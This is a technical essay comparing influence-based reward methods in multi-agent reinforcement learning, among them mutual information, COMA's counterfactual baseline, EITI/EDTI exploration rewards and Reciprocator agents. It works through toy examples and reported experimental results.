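Researchers have not settled on one way to train or measure communication. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) compares 29 publications and finds no method that is best for every problem. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on languages that agents develop themselves. It finds that measures such as speaker consistency are fairly well established but less common than measures of what messages mean. It adds that the ideal value of a measure is probably neither its maximum nor its minimum, and that it varies with the system. An influence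 reward, by contrast, always increases with the score.

*Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) uses positive signalling to evaluate messages. In one version of its system, the agents coordinated less successfully than in a version that linked their models through shared message variables, even though their messages reflected the environment well.

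Other systems still train agents to influence each other through messages. *PIMAEX* (2025) scores messages with the counterfactual method of Jaques and colleagues. CORAL, the method in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025), trains agents to influence others, predict the environment, and keep messages coherent. Without the influence objective, agents needed almost twice as many interactions to match the full method in unfamiliar environments, and their final performance fell in the more random ones. This suggests that rewarding influence can help when other objectives also shape the messages. It does not establish how random the messages were, because a receiver can benefit from partly noisy messages, as in the apple example.

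## Influence measured by another agent's expected reward

In the apple example, the influencer earned as much mutual-information reward for a false alarm as for a signal that led the responder to an apple. The responder's own reward would distinguish the two, since a wasted trip lowers it and an apple raises it. Several methods therefore score an agent by the change it causes in another agent's expected reward, or in a whole team's reward.

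### Subtracting the average

Suppose that the responder in the copying game earns 1 point for going left and nothing for going right. It can expect 0.9 points after the influencer goes left and 0.1 after the influencer goes right. If V(a) is the responder's expected reward after action a, the influencer's score is

d(a) = V(a) − Σ π(a′) V(a′).

The sum is the baseline, the reward we would expect the responder to get if we knew the influencer's policy but not its action. As before, p is the probability that the influencer goes left.

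| p | Baseline | Score for left | Score for right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.82 | +0.08 | −0.72 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.892 | +0.008 | −0.792 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | −0.80, if it ever occurred | 0 |

The average is zero in every row because the baseline is the average of V(a) under the same policy. An influencer that flips a coin therefore earns no more than one that always goes left, whereas the mutual-information reward gave the coin-flipping influencer an extra 0.531 bits.

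The influencer can still learn from this score. At p = 90%, left scores 0.08 and right scores −0.72, so a policy-gradient method makes left more common. If the policy uses preferences θ(a), as in the copying game, the expected update to θ(a) is π(a)d(a), which equals the gradient of the responder's expected reward. The influencer eventually learns to always go left.

This works only because the algorithm treats each score as a number from the environment and ignores the baseline's dependence on the policy. Ignoring that dependence made no difference with mutual information. Here, an algorithm that included it would be maximizing an average that is always zero, so it would learn nothing. The signed score also doesn't measure how much good an agent does, since the always-left influencer scores zero even though no policy helps the responder more.

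*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) used this baseline in COMA, a method for training teams whose members all receive the same reward, so that no agent can easily tell whether its own action or a teammate's was responsible. An older solution, difference rewards, subtracts from the team's reward what the team would have received without the agent (*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), or with a default action in place of the agent's own. But this usually requires a simulator, and it is often unclear which default to choose.

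COMA instead trains a network, the critic, to estimate the team's future reward Q(s,u) from the situation s and everyone's actions u. Agent i's score is

A(s,u) = Q(s,u) − Σ π(u′ᵢ) Q(s,(u₋ᵢ,u′ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions u′ᵢ, and u₋ᵢ, the teammates' actions, stay as they were. For any baseline b that doesn't depend on the action the agent actually took, the expected contribution to the gradient is

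−Σ π(u) ∇log π(u) b = −b ∇Σ π(u) = −b ∇1 = 0.

The baseline therefore reduces the noise in learning without changing its expected direction.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft battles and compared it with a version that kept the central critic but subtracted an ordinary estimate of the situation's value:

| Battle | COMA, wins | Ordinary baseline, wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines per side | 87% | 83% |
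| 5 marines per side | 81% | 71% |
| 5 wraiths per side | 82% | 76% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots per side | 47% | 39% |

A separate rule made the agents explore randomly by giving every action a minimum probability. These minimums added up to 50% at the start of training and fell to 2% over 750 episodes. The designer therefore controlled the randomness, and the score did not reward the agents for adding more.

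### Removing the sign

A designer who wanted to reward influence of any kind, helpful or harmful, might use the absolute value of d(a) or its square. Either choice brings back the incentive to randomize:

| p | Absolute score, left | Absolute score, right | Average absolute score | Average squared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.144 | 0.058 |
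| 99% | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.80, if it ever occurred | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 2p(1 − p) × 0.8 and p(1 − p) × 0.8². At p = 90%, a right turn earns nine times as much as a left turn, even though it leaves the responder 0.8 points worse off. The influencer therefore learns to go right more often, until it goes right half the time. With more than two actions, both averages are highest when the influencer splits its choices equally between the most helpful action and the most harmful one.

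As with mutual information, a fixed reference would remove this incentive, but the influencer might then settle on the most harmful action.

### Two rewards for exploring together

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, tested a reward based on mutual information and one based on expected reward in tasks where agents have to find rewards that depend on cooperation. In a task called pass, two agents start in the same room and must both reach a second room through a door that stays open only while an agent stands on a switch. Each room has a switch, so one agent must hold the door open while the other goes through, and the second must then hold it open from the far side for the first. They earn 1,000 points once both are through. Each agent also receives a curiosity bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, but this gives it no particular reason to help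 its partner.

The first reward, exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI), pays agent 1

log [p(s₂′|s₁,s₂,a₁,a₂) / p(s₂′|s₂,a₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the agents' states, a₁ and a₂ are their actions, and s₂′ is agent 2's next state. Its average is the mutual information between agent 2's next state and agent 1's state and action, given agent 2's own state and action.

Suppose agent 2 keeps trying to walk through the door and s₂ is only its position. If agent 1 always holds the door open, both probabilities are 1 and the EITI reward is 0. If agent 1 holds it open half the time, the reward is 1 bit per attempt, whether or not agent 2 gets through.

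In practice, Wang and colleagues estimated these probabilities from counts over all of training, which delays the effect. If the door was open in 100 of the first 1,000 attempts, the reward for holding it open is 3.32 bits. After another 1,000 attempts, all with the door open, that reward is still 0.86 bits, but the reward for leaving the door closed would be 1.15 bits.

The second reward, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), uses a quantity that Wang and colleagues call the value of interaction:

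VoI = E[Q₂(s,a,s₂′) − Q₂*(s₂,a₂,s₂′)].

Q₂ is agent 2's expected reward given both agents' states and actions, and Q₂* is the same quantity averaged over what agent 1 might have been doing. For training, they turn this into a reward for agent 1:

u₂ + γ [1 − p(s₂′|s₂,a₂) / p(s₂′|s₁,s₂,a₁,a₂)] V₂(s′).

Here u₂ is agent 2's curiosity bonus, γ is the discount factor, and V₂(s′) is the reward agent 2 can expect from the new state, including further curiosity bonuses. The bracket never exceeds the EITI reward in natural-log units, because 1 − 1/x ≤ ln x. EDTI thus multiplies a similar measure of influence by the reward agent 2 can expect.

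This training formula doesn't always average to zero. Suppose that agent 2 can expect 4 points if it gets through the door and 1 point if it doesn't, and that agent 1 holds the door open in a share q of attempts. Leaving out u₂ and the discount, agent 1 earns:

| Agent 1's behaviour | Plain signed difference | EDTI formula |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the door open | 3(1 − q) | 4(1 − q) |
| Leaves it closed | −3q | q |
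| Average | 0 | 5q(1 − q) |

The EDTI formula rewards agent 1 even for leaving the door closed. Its negative terms come from outcomes that agent 1's behaviour made less likely. When movement is deterministic, agent 1 makes those outcomes impossible, so they never appear in the data and can't cancel the positive terms. At q = 80%, both actions earn 0.8 points, so an agent that learned from this term alone would leave the door closed one time in five. The task reward discourages this because a closed door delays both agents, and Wang and colleagues report no such behaviour.

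"Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration" lists five methods that learned the Pass task: EITI, EDTI, a central controller with a curiosity bonus, an earlier method for coordinating curiosity, and a reward based on agent 2's immediate reward. The list does not include a plain difference between two learned value estimates, which the paper also tested, or the social influence reward and COMA, each with an added curiosity bonus. It also does not include a version that added agent 2's expected reward without a baseline, which the paper reports was too noisy because it also reflected agent 2's own exploration.

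### Where EITI and EDTI diverge

Wang and colleagues ran five tasks with five random seeds each and reported the results as learning curves:

| Task | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Get two agents through a door | Both succeed; EITI picks out the switches and door sooner |
| Secret-room | Get two agents into the right one of three rooms | EDTI does better |
| Push-box | Push a box that moves only if both agents push together | Both earn far more than the baselines, which struggle to earn anything |
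| Island | Collect treasures worth 10 points or jointly catch a beast worth 300 | Both learn to catch the beast quickly |
| Large-island | The same with four agents and a beast worth 600 | Both outperform simplified versions |

Secret-room shows the difference between EITI and EDTI most clearly. A switch in the starting room opens all three doors, and each of the other rooms has a switch for its own door. This makes six combinations of switch and door, but only two involve the room with the reward. After 7,400 training updates, EITI still did not distinguish between the three doors. EDTI was noisy at first because curiosity bonuses make every unfamiliar room valuable, but it identified the two useful combinations as those bonuses shrank. In pass, where every combination was useful, EITI identified them within 100 updates, while EDTI took about 2,100.

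Later comparisons are less favourable to EDTI. Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, ran both rewards for 20,000 updates, with ten runs each:

| Method | Push-box, average reward | Secret-room, success |
|---|---|---|
| Fayad and Ibrahim's method | 146.66 | 68% |
| EDTI | 135.84 | 34% |
| Social influence reward | 86.67 | 25% |
| EITI | 75.09 | 46% |

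In Fayad and Ibrahim's experiments, EITI did better than EDTI in secret-room, the reverse of the original result. They were promoting a competing method, so they may have tuned the others less carefully. In push-box, the standard deviation of EITI's reward was 78.54, larger than its average, so the ranking there is uncertain too.

In *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021) used Wang and colleagues' published code and found that neither EITI nor EDTI solved pass, secret-room or push-box within 3 million steps. The code collects 16,384 steps between updates, so this was about 183 updates, far fewer than EDTI had needed to highlight the door in pass. With the same settings and much longer training, both rewards reached 80% success in secret-room. When Liu and colleagues halved the number of steps between updates, EDTI reached 59.6%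 and EITI 54.8% after more than 500 million steps.

I trust the explanation for why EDTI ignores useless doors more than the claim that it speeds up learning. The comparisons measure rewards and success rates, so they don't show whether EITI made agents more erratic than EDTI did.

### Returning help and harm

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, use the same baseline for agents with separate interests. Their agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance of how much a partner has helped or harmed them. If VI(partner→self) is the partner's effect on the Reciprocator's expected reward, and VI(self→partner) is the reverse, then

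balance now = previous balance + VI(partner→self) − VI(self→partner),

reciprocal reward = previous balance × VI(self→partner).

A Reciprocator earns extra reward for helping a partner that has helped it and for retaliating against one that has harmed it. The balance of past help and harm is already fixed when the Reciprocator acts, so with the plain signed difference, the reciprocal reward averages to zero over the Reciprocator's own policy. In one of the two games, Zhou and colleagues used a version of Wang and colleagues' formula with the ratio of probabilities, so the reward may not have averaged to exactly zero there.

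In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Two ordinary learners averaged a reward of −1.98, while two Reciprocators averaged −1.06. When a Reciprocator played an ordinary learner, the Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and the learner −1.06. A method trained to manipulate learning opponents gained only a small advantage over Reciprocators, averaging −0.98 to their −1.06.

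The other game, Coins, gives an agent 1 point for any coin it picks up but penalizes the other agent if the coin belonged to that agent. Two Reciprocators learned to collect mostly their own coins and earned about 8 points each per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with a published result of about 2 points for LOLA-OM, which models how its opponent learns. Playing with a Reciprocator also led an ordinary learner to favour its own coins.

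One run of the prisoner's dilemma illustrates a drawback of the own-policy baseline. As the ordinary learner began to cooperate reliably, its measured influence on the Reciprocator fell towards zero. The Reciprocator then had little reason to reciprocate and started to defect. This harmed its partner, which also defected more often, until the reciprocal reward brought both back to cooperation and the cycle repeated. Zhou and colleagues explain the cycle this way, and their explanation follows from the formula, under which a partner that always cooperates has no measured influence.

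Estimating the baseline from several past episodes partly addresses this, because a partner's recent improvement still counts for a while. It is also meant to prevent opponents from manipulating the baseline by changing their behaviour. The fixed references in the earlier section would give a reliable partner lasting credit, but the designer would have to decide what counts as normal treatment.

### Knowing what the other agent wants

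All these methods require information about rewards that the basic social influence reward does not. Wang and colleagues give agents access to each other's rewards and value estimates during training, and Zhou and colleagues assume that every agent can see the rewards the others receive. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, particularly if a team shares one reward. When the other agent is a person, someone has to estimate what that person wants, a step that Myers and colleagues designed their assistant to avoid. Suppose the designer in the copying game wrongly believed that the responder wanted to go right. The signed score would then train the influencer to go right every time, and the responder would earn 0.8 points less per turn than if the influencer always went left.

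Even a perfect estimate of the other agent's reward doesn't measure how much its behaviour changed. If the responder copies the influencer but gets the same reward whether it goes left or right, every signed score is zero, although an influencer that flips a coin still gets 0.531 bits of mutual information. If the responder always goes left and the influencer can put an apple there, the influencer changes the responder's reward without changing the responder's behaviour.

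Zhou and colleagues criticize the social influence reward because its divergence can't distinguish changes that improve the other agent's returns from changes that reduce them, and Fayad and Ibrahim object that the reward ignores the quality of influence. Both criticisms are fair if the designer wants cooperation. But expected reward can't reliably show whether one agent is steering another, because an agent can completely redirect another agent's behavior without changing that agent's expected reward.
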